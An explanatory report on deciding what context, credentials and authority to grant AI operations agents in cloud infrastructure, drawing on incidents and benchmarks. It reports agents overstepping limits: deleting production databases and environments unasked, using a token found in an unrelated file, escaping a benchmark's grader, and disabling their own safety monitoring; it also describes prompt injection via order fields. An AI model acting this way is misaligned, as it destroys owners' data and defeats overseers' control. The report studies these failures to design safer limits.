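# Deciding how much operational context and authority to give AI agents in infrastructure

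## What an operations agent is given, and who decides

An operations agent is an AI model with software tools that investigates faults in running cloud systems and sometimes repairs them. Cloud systems are the programs and databases a company runs on machines it rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Before the agent can be useful, someone has to decide what it may read about those systems, which credentials it holds and what it may change.

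AWS's operations agent, AWS DevOps Agent, gained the ability to create or modify customers' resources only on 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new* page. By default, this ability is off and read-only actions are on. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that most businesses have a person review critical decisions before an agent acts, and that many users feel waiting for review defeats the purpose of automation.

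### Cloud operations and a slow checkout

Cloud operations is the work of keeping cloud systems running. Monitoring software raises an alert when something seems wrong, and an on-call engineer looks for the cause (diagnosis) and gets the service working again (repair). Operations teams also put new versions of programs into use (deployment), which can introduce faults.

Suppose an online shop runs 30 services, each a separate program with its own job. Engineers deploy a new version of the checkout service, and checkout slows down. The checkout logs contain customers' email addresses. Engineers can roll back the service's configuration (restore its previous settings) in about a minute, but nobody can rebuild the order database if both it and its backups are lost.

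The engineer on call starts with telemetry, the data that running systems emit about themselves. It includes logs (records of individual events), metrics (measurements such as response time) and traces (the path of one request through several services). The services run on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which Kubernetes starts programs, restarts them when they crash and spreads them across the hardware. A cluster is divided into namespaces, and checkout might have its own. Faults that have happened before may have a runbook, a written procedure for dealing with them. To look at any of this, a person or program needs an access role (a named set of permissions) and usually a token (a string of characters that proves the right to use them). Anyone who copies a token can normally use it until it expires.

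Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* that this material has grown faster than the teams that maintain it. Much of the useful context sits in tickets, manuals and handover notes, which suit a language model well. In their example, which is very close to the slow checkout, an agent retrieves the recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish between explanations, and proposes a remedy such as a rollback. Any change then goes through policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system. AWS similarly says that its agent correlates telemetry, code and deployment data, names a root cause, and drafts a plan that includes a way to revert the fix. In June 2026 AWS (2026) added a preview in which the agent also reviews and tests code changes before release. The same product can therefore assess the new checkout version before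 release and investigate the slowdown afterwards.

### Three separate grants

An agent's operational context is everything it can read about the environment, and its authority is everything it can change through any credential or tool within its reach. Credentials connect the two, but the organization should decide on them separately, because it can change any one of the three grants (context, credentials or authority) without changing the others.

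The clearest example is a change to what the agent can read. The shop can mask the email addresses in the checkout logs before the agent receives them, without changing the agent's role or the repairs it may carry out.

Two agents with the same permissions can pose different risks if their credentials are stolen. Suppose both can inspect the checkout namespace but change nothing in it, and one uses a key file that works for years. A thief who breaks into that agent could still use the key a year later. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* guide describes an alternative for Kubernetes that gives the agent read-only access without a long-lived credential. Administrators can limit this access to certain namespaces and revoke it.

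An engineer's test of the new AWS feature, three days after its release, illustrates the action grant. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) gave the agent a role with AWS's ready-made *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, which allows every operation on every resource, apart from nine families of identity and account services. Takayama then deleted a firewall rule to break a database connection and asked the agent to restore the rule. The role allowed this, but the repair failed because AWS also keeps its own list of operations the agent may perform, and restoring a firewall rule was not on it. In a second scenario, the fault was a missing network route. Adding a route was on the list, and the agent fixed the fault after Takayama pressed the approve button. The role was the same both times, so the different outcomes came from the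 action scope, meaning the operations the agent may carry out and the resources they apply to.

According to the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the role sets the agent's maximum permissions. For each change that an operator approves, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and its resources. The operation succeeds only if both the role and the temporary credentials allow it.

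An action grant can also be partial. Bilal and colleagues separate the power to propose a change from the power to apply it, so an agent could write the checkout rollback and leave a person to run it. They describe each level of autonomy by its read-only tools, its write tools, and the gates the agent cannot bypass. The scheme is tidy, but it doesn't treat credentials separately, even though that is where the grants overlap.

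IAMTrail, which tracks changes to AWS policies, lists 3,061 permitted actions on its *ReadOnlyAccess* page for AWS's standard "read-only" policy and rates the policy high risk. An agent with this policy can read stored secrets where the encryption settings allow, the settings of small hosted programs (where developers often leave passwords), and any file in any storage bucket, although other controls in a customer's account may block some of this. Suppose the checkout agent has only read access but finds the password to the order database. It could then use whatever rights the password's owner has, which may well include writing. An agent's effective authority is everything it can in fact cause, including through credentials it finds and tools with wider rights than its own. This can be much broader than the permissions listed on the agent's own role.

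### Who decides

Several people usually decide what an operations agent is given, not always knowingly. With AWS's agent, an administrator at the customer creates what AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* page calls an Agent Space, and defines which accounts the agent can reach, which outside tools it connects to and which staff may use it. AWS suggests separate spaces for separate teams, for production and test systems, or for individual services. The administrator then picks a role. AWS offers to create one automatically, to reuse one another administrator made earlier, or to build one from a template that limits the services and resources within reach, which is the only option that makes the administrator think about scope at that point.

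It is not obvious how tight that scope should be. AWS advises read-only permissions, named operations instead of wildcards, and access only to services the application uses. It also warns on the same page that an agent with too little access may miss causes in supporting infrastructure outside its boundary. If checkout is slow because of a cache that four other services share, an agent confined to checkout's own resources may not find the cause.

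The vendor makes decisions too. AWS chooses which operations its agent supports. By Takayama's account, the agent also refuses to delete databases, storage or running machines, even if the customer's role allows it and the operator approves, on the ground that people should do this with their own credentials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which developers limit permissions to the current task, the companies deploying agents decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms supply the isolated environments that make enforcement possible.

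The person who approves an agent's actions is the last to decide what it may do. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports on one week of command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users said yes 97.1% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. It is more telling that 13.4% of sessions began with approvals turned off altogether. Kiro now offers a middle option that lets users hand part of the decision to a second AI model, which approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user about the rest. These figures come from a coding tool, and operators running a shop's servers may be more careful.

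AWS's Greenlight service, in preview since 1 December 2026, aims to turn a customer's written policies into checks that an agent cannot skip. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* report rightly points out that a reliably enforced rule can still be wrong. It adds that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's permissions, whatever identity the company gives it.

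### Least privilege and contextual integrity

Two older ideas help with these choices. The first, from computer security, is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The second, from the philosophy of privacy, is contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) holds that gathering and passing on information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. Later work describes each flow of information by five parameters, including the sender and the recipient.

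Under least privilege, the agent should see the email addresses in the checkout logs only if it needs them to find the fault. Contextual integrity depends instead on whether customers who gave an address to get a receipt could expect it to end up in those logs. In her later book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) writes that people care most about information flowing appropriately, not simply about restricting it.

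Least privilege has been the official ideal for half a century, but few organisations achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which people and programs with cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed. One practical reason was that companies could not issue employees new permissions for every task, so they settled for one set per job title. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

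That seems right for a task like "roll back the checkout configuration", but it is much less clear for "find out why checkout is slow". The second task doesn't specify which of the 30 services the agent has to look at, and finding that out is most of the diagnosis. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an open research problem, because people underspecify their requests and some of the additional context that could fill the gaps comes from untrustworthy sources.

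The principle also applies at more than one level. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five, and the shop could set each of them:

- which tools the agent sees at all (does it need one that can drop a database?)
- whether the current step calls for the tool the agent has picked
- the details of the call, such as whose configuration it rolls back
- how much data comes back, and with which fields masked
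- how much authority the agent can hand to a helper agent

### Three sources of harm and one limit

The blast radius of an action or a credential is how much of a system, its data and its users could be harmed if the action is wrong or the credential is stolen. Rolling back the checkout configuration has a small blast radius, but a credential that can erase both the order database and its backups may put the whole business at risk.

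An agent could misuse such a credential for different reasons. It might make a mistake, such as deleting old orders because it concluded that they were slowing checkout down. It might pursue something its operators do not want. For example, a model rewarded in training for closing incidents could learn to silence the alert without fixing the fault. Or an outsider might manipulate it, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A customer could type a command into the delivery-notes field of an order, the checkout service would copy it into a log, and the agent would read the log while looking for the fault.

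The first two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Both may appear as overreach, an action beyond what the instruction or task called for, with no attacker involved. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) likewise lists misinterpretation and misalignment alongside prompt injection as causes of "rogue actions". It adds that the potential impact of any such action, whatever its cause, grows with the agent's capabilities and tools.

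The shop can protect its order database and backups from mistaken, misaligned and hijacked agents in the same way, by keeping every credential that can erase them out of the agent's reach. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued, however sophisticated its reasoning, so the protection should keep working as agents become more capable.

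Training and instructions don't have this property. Training a model to ignore planted commands doesn't prevent honest misdiagnoses, and training it to diagnose better may leave it just as easy to hijack. Even against the failure it targets, training only lowers the probability. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a safeguard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests and point out that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A line in the prompt such as "never touch the order database" works only if the model reads it correctly and complies, and neither is certain. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that an agent's blast radius depends on what it can actually do, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of those capabilities.

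The argument is strong, but it only addresses how much damage an agent can do. An agent with permission to roll back checkout can still do it at the wrong moment, for any of the three reasons, so training and instructions remain useful for making that rarer. Díaz and colleagues want both kinds of defence, partly because fixed restrictions don't adapt to context and can stop an agent from doing useful work. The argument also holds only if the limit covers the agent's effective authority. If the shop withholds the database credential from the agent's role but leaves the password in a settings file the agent can read, the agent can still get into the database.

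## What happened when agents held too much authority

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, the service that shows AWS customers their spending, went down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's AI agents had caused the outage. Amazon blames a misconfigured role. On either account, the agent had more authority than anyone had meant to give it.

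### The Cost Explorer interruption

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make certain changes to the system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays their account, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the programs, machines and settings that make up one running copy of a system. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

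Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls" and said that only one service in one of its 39 regions was affected, and that no customers had inquired about it. The company had already told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It didn't say whether this engineer had kept that default, or give details of how AWS restored the service. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon also didn't confirm or deny that Kiro had deleted a production environment (the live one that customers use).

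Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second interruption, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

### Whether "user error" answers the charge

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as blaming "user error, not AI error". With this explanation, Amazon comes close to conceding that Kiro held too much authority. If the engineer's role was broader than intended, and Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions, then Kiro could do things that nobody had meant it to do, whoever made the error.

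The disagreement is over whether the agent's decision also mattered. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Anyone who held the role did have the same power, but it is much less obvious that an engineer would have chosen to delete a live environment to fix it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but a single interruption can neither support nor refute a claim about rates.

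Correcting the role might not have been enough either. Even a correctly configured engineer's role covers a normal month's work, so under the principle of least privilege it could still be too broad for Kiro's single task. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production. On that view, Amazon is right that the problem isn't specific to AI, but this does little to excuse the company. Engadget adds that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, so it was encouraging engineers to lend the agent their permissions.

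AWS has since required peer review for production access and introduced staff training. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with the explanation that a user simply made a mistake. They seem compatible, though, because a second reviewer could catch a person's badly configured role as well as an agent's bad plan. A role without permission to delete the environment would have been the simplest way to prevent the reported deletion, since it doesn't rely on the reviewer paying attention.

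Such a limit would miss a kind of failure that came up in a later dispute at Amazon. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference disappeared before the staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

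If that is right, the tool contributed to an outage through the engineer's authority alone, so narrowing the tool's permissions would have changed nothing. Limiting how far one engineer's change could spread would have helped, and Amazon says its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

The Financial Times also reported that Amazon now required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denies adding any such requirement. The denial concerns the retail business and does not affect the peer-review rule that Amazon itself announced for AWS.

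### A course platform deleted during a clean-up

Outsiders know little about what Kiro did, step by step. The developer responsible for a loss on 26 February 2026 described it in much more detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The developer, alexeyondata, runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a site that teaches data engineering.

The developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different, smaller website to AWS. The developer let the agent run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records which resources it manages in a "state file". The agent had recommended keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but the developer put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

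The state file was still on the developer's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create everything again. The developer noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, the developer copied over the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file, saying this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time.

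The developer thought that sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform, along with all the automatic snapshots (saved copies of the database). Two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries disappeared from the developer's account, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found one snapshot that the developer couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

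A person was watching this agent and had already stopped it once that evening, but the danger now came from a state file the agent had swapped, and nothing in the command showed this. The developer now reviews every Terraform plan, runs every command by hand, and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. The one limit that would have prevented the loss is the separation the agent had recommended, provided it also covered credentials. An agent with credentials for only the new website couldn't have deleted the course platform, whichever state file it loaded.

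### PocketOS and the domain token

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

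The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers test changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token that would authorize the deletion, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold production data.

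Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could do anything else. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the hosting company Railway, describes it as a long-lived token, stored on the user's machine, that covered the entire account. PocketOS had never decided to let the agent delete production data, but the token gave the agent that authority in practice.

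Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token was so broad. Crane writes that every Railway token effectively carries full rights and that users have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious to users creating a token. They mean partly different things by a narrower token. Railway's options limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted to limit which operations it allows. A token created to manage one project's live domains, and limited to that project, could presumably still have deleted its live database. A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the agent.

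As far as Crane could tell, the backups were gone too. Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and PocketOS's most recent other copy was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane wrote all this about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disasters, and on 27 April Crane confirmed that the company had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported. Accounts that rely only on Crane's first post therefore overstate the permanent loss, though not the disruption that weekend.

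Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent called an older interface that carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. An agent could still make the same request, but the owner would have two days to reverse it.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered their data because a provider held a copy that the agent's credentials couldn't access. Neither owner had known the copy existed, so the recovery was luck from their point of view. An organisation that wants the same protection has to arrange such a copy itself and test restoring from it.

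Crane had also relied on written rules. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both included an instruction to avoid destructive actions that nobody had requested. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the action. Whatever the explanation, the rules were in place and didn't prevent the deletion. Agents can also read permission into instructions that don't give it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

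### A live database in place of a scratch one

In late July 2026, a developer trying Claude Code for the first time lost a live database within ten minutes, according to the developer's own Reddit post. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces an excerpt of the post, and Antipov's Russian-language article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) retells it in more detail.

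The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, was connected directly to the site's live database at the hosting service Supabase. The developer had let it read the code, run commands, and fix problems in the database's structure and content on its own.

For the structure, the agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's tables. Its `prisma migrate diff` command compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, it can replay all the earlier changes in a scratch database, called a "shadow database", which Prisma wipes first so that the replay starts from nothing. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

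Prisma reset all 22 tables. The site lost its user records and reviews, along with almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migration files that Prisma replayed didn't include them. The agent then stopped, checked the damage, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

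Prisma itself attributes such losses to failures of tools. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) explains that Prisma wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and that many hosted services require the developer to enter its address by hand. The documentation could only warn against entering the wrong one. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, but the diagnosis is sound. It also exposes a weakness in relying on people to approve dangerous commands, since a reviewer who would certainly question a command called "reset" could easily approve one called "diff".

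Madden also concedes that no tool can restrain a process that has the database credentials. The surest single limit would have been to give the agent access only to a test copy. The developer would then have had to apply the finished changes to the live site separately, but that seems a small inconvenience when a change can wipe 22 tables.

### What collections of incidents add

Four losses are too few to show which causes are common. The best-known attempt to count them comes from Cyera, which sells data security products and so benefits if the problem looks large. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a Claude model, and reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases that matter to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation directly,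 with no outside attacker.

The numbers are too inconsistent to show how common each cause is. Elsewhere in the same article, Halamish and Tokarev define the 188 cases differently, as ones that involved companies' production environments. The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. They also mostly sort cases by what happened, such as deletion or wasted money, and much less by why. The cases include robotaxis that froze in traffic, which has little to do with cloud permissions. A month after Crane had confirmed the recovery, Halamish and Tokarev still wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some of its data. The collection does show that there are many public reports of this kind.

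YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, from a research project on safer file systems for agents, has a clearer method. It covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, counting each event once and excluding cases where the agent correctly carried out a destructive action the user had requested. The reports include 158 confirmed incidents, and the rest are demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. A report could have more than one cause. The model was the root cause in 58% of the reports, and the software around it, including its permission rules and defences, played a part in 78%.

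Those figures overlap heavily, so in many cases the model made a bad choice and the software didn't block it. That also seems the most likely explanation of the Kiro case if the Financial Times and Amazon both have the facts right. In the cases where the researchers could tell, 40% of the damage could not be fully undone.

Most of these reports come from GitHub, where developers complain about lost files, so the percentages may not apply to cloud systems. The paper also proposes a remedy, a file system that enforces limits beneath the model, and its findings favour that remedy. The counts are still worth considering, since the paper at least states what they include.

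### What the cases cannot show

None of these sources counts the times an agent held the same authority and did no harm, so nobody can use them to work out how risky that authority was. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If companies gave agents ten times as many tasks in that period, a tenfold rise in accidents would mean the risk per task hadn't changed.

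We also can't tell from these cases whether agents cause more of these failures than engineers and scripts do for the same amount of work. In October 2025, AWS had a 15-hour outage that disrupted services including Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. The company blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. That outage was far more serious than the loss of Cost Explorer in one region.

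The publicly known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. The deletion of a database in nine seconds attracts attention, and all four losses described here were deletions, if the Financial Times is right about Kiro. In the YoloFS collection, deletions make up only 39% of the cases, while wrongly written files make up 44% and leaks and improper reading 17%. Halamish and Tokarev think that exposed secrets and bypassed permissions are heavily under-reported, because companies can fix them quietly or may never notice them. Small firms and individual developers may also be over-represented, because they publish accounts of their own disasters, whereas the Cost Explorer story came out through anonymous employees.

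In hindsight, the drawbacks of the limits suggested here are easy to overlook. Each limit would have blocked one accident that we now understand, but it would also have blocked some useful work that nobody has counted. Nobody files an incident report when an agent with a narrow role finds the cause of a slow checkout at three in the morning but has to wait for an engineer to fix it.

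## What more access gains: how well agents diagnose and repair

To weigh the risk of damage against the benefits, an organisation needs to know how often an agent finds faults and how often it fixes them. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, standard tests in which they deliberately break a running system, hand it to an agent and check the result. Most of these tests involve both read and write access, so separating what each contributes takes some work.

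### Twenty broken applications

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually strict test of repair. Its 20 tasks use complete applications: thirteen use a chat system modelled on Slack, six use the business software ERPNext, and one uses Saleor, a platform for online shops. Simulated users send requests throughout each task. The faults are ordinary ones, such as a database that rejects every write or a maintenance job that runs at a bad moment.

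Every agent has an hour and can read metrics and logs. Beyond that, each has one of three kinds of access. A "confined" agent gets a few specific controls for diagnosis and repair. A "shell-visible" agent can also run commands inside selected parts of the application, but mostly can't change files there. A "build-capable" agent can edit a service's source code and rebuild it.

After the agent declares that it has finished, software runs two sets of checks that the agent can't see. The first keeps traffic going for three minutes and compares response times and errors with those of the healthy system. The second restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and confirms that the agent changed nothing outside the permitted scope and left protected data intact. A trial passes only if both sets succeed, so an agent that quiets the alarm by emptying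 a queue of waiting jobs fails.

Fu and colleagues ran ten models three times per task at every available reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 trials. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting, passed 64.3% of the time. (Elsewhere they give its result as 65% and as 60%, a difference of only three passes in 60 trials.) Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came last with 26%. Even GPT-6 Astra was inconsistent, with an average 41% chance of passing the same task three times in a row.

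Of 1,948 failures, 448 involved a change that the task didn't permit. Among the 439 with detailed records, 261 affected a subsystem other than the one with the fault, and 51 altered protected settings of the database server. A narrower action scope would have blocked these changes, although the agent might still not have found the right repair. Agents can also get around tight controls. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 used a flaw in the setup to run its own code in the part of the cluster that graded it, so its effective authority was wider than anyone intended.

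In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every step of the correct fix, but only 59% of those trials passed. Of the 672 that failed, 340 did so only because the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a backlog was still draining when the agent stopped, but more often the agent hadn't cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. Another 329 failed a safety check, often because the agent had made things worse with a further adjustment. In 38 of these, it corrected the limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

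The timings don't support making agents wait longer before they declare success. After a full fix, agents that declared within two minutes of their last correct step passed 72% of the time, and those that took ten minutes or more passed 19%. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern within individual tasks, so it isn't just that hard tasks take longer. Selection may still explain part of it, since an agent that sees the service still failing will naturally keep working. The researchers advise testing the repair under load and then leaving it alone, which seems right whether the extra time causes the failures or results from them.

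More reasoning barely improved the pass rate. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while the cost per trial more than doubled.

Fu and colleagues' benchmark includes three kinds of access, but its design can't isolate the effect of each, and they don't report pass rates by access. An agent can edit and rebuild code only in tasks where the fault is in the code, so the kind of access varies with the kind of fault. The kind of fault also varies with the application. All six ERPNext tasks combine two faults in the running system, while the chat tasks have faults in settings or code. If agents that could rebuild code passed more often, the reason could be that code faults were easier to fix. Tasks also differ widely in difficulty (agents passed one 1% of the time and another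 77%), so one or two tasks could decide the comparison. A fair test would give the same agent the same fault under each kind of access. The benchmark could do this for code faults, where all three kinds of access are possible.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores diagnosis and repair separately on 90 problems, ranging from wrong settings to failing disks. The agent first submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. It can use any command in Kubernetes' control tool, which gives it much wider authority than in Incident-Arena. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in three agents. Depending on the combination of model and agent, 38% to 73% of the problems were diagnosed correctly and 40% to 79% were repaired.

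On these figures, repair is no harder than diagnosis, which is surprising given Incident-Arena's results. One reason is that SREGym's repair check tests whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy but, according to Fu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, not what else the agent changed.

The other reason is that wide authority lets an agent succeed without understanding the fault. Repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis, and still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new theory and tried again. One agent, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Retrying is useful on a test cluster, but on a live checkout service each extra attempt is another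 change that customers may notice.

Agents score lower when only safe repairs count. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared human database administrators with eight automated systems on 106 faults set up in live PostgreSQL databases. Six of the systems were general models and two were specialised database agents running on GPT-5.5. The administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Across all 848 automated runs, agents diagnosed 32.7% of the faults, fixed 19.6% and fixed 12.4% safely, so more than a third of the working fixes seem to have broken a safety rule.

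That comparison dates from July 2026, and newer models score higher on a similar test. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains 454 database faults. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, and most scored below 45. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 17.9%, because they combine the result of the repair with the quality of a written report, which is graded by a model. The gap between agents and administrators may well have narrowed, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

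*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) separates diagnosing a fault from choosing the repair, which neither database benchmark does. It uses 302 incidents in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop with services such as checkout, and tests models from five Chinese families: Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM. The strongest versions named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. But when they had both the service and the type of fault right, they chose an invalid action in 39.5% to 62.0% of incidents. Usually they chose the wrong operation, such as restarting a service when the problem was that it couldn't look up another service's address.

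Whether the models chose a valid action depended heavily on the type of fault. When the remedy was to restart a service or run more copies of it, they chose a valid action at least 92% of the time. They never chose one for address lookup faults, even though they nearly always identified the service.

A score of exactly zero for all five models is a little suspicious, and may understate what they can do. Qi and colleagues accept only actions on a prepared list, with every required detail filled in, and about 30% of the rejected plans failed because of how they were put together. They also create the faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disturbs a system from outside. Clark and colleagues object to this method in other benchmarks because the only real way to fix such a fault is to switch the tool off.

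In the same study, Qi and colleagues also tested a fixed table that assigns one remedy to each type of fault. Given the correct diagnosis, the table produced a valid action 59.9% of the time. The best model, GLM, did so for 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly, so on this test it was hardly better than the table at choosing repairs.

### Sixty faults in one run

In the tests so far, an agent is given one incident and told that something is wrong. An agent that runs unattended has to notice problems by itself, sometimes several at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, with around six active at a time, followed by another half hour of observation. Every two minutes, the agent reads the alerts so far and decides what to do. For each fault, it can earn credit for grouping the related alerts, then for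 locating the cause, then for repairing it.

Of the ten methods compared, nine used a language model (Kimi K2.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna). The best scored 41.3 out of 100. It groups alerts by fixed rules and then calls the model once for a diagnosis and a repair plan. A runbook program that uses no language model came second with 33.5. The best method located the causes of 49% of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

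The conditions were harsh because each fault disappeared by itself after four to twelve minutes, and the agent had less than two minutes to act each time it woke. The models are also weaker than the leaders in Incident-Arena. In runs with only five faults, one agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish, compared with none in the full test, although these shorter runs differed in other ways too. We therefore can't infer much from the repair rate about how today's best models would manage a quiet night at the shop.

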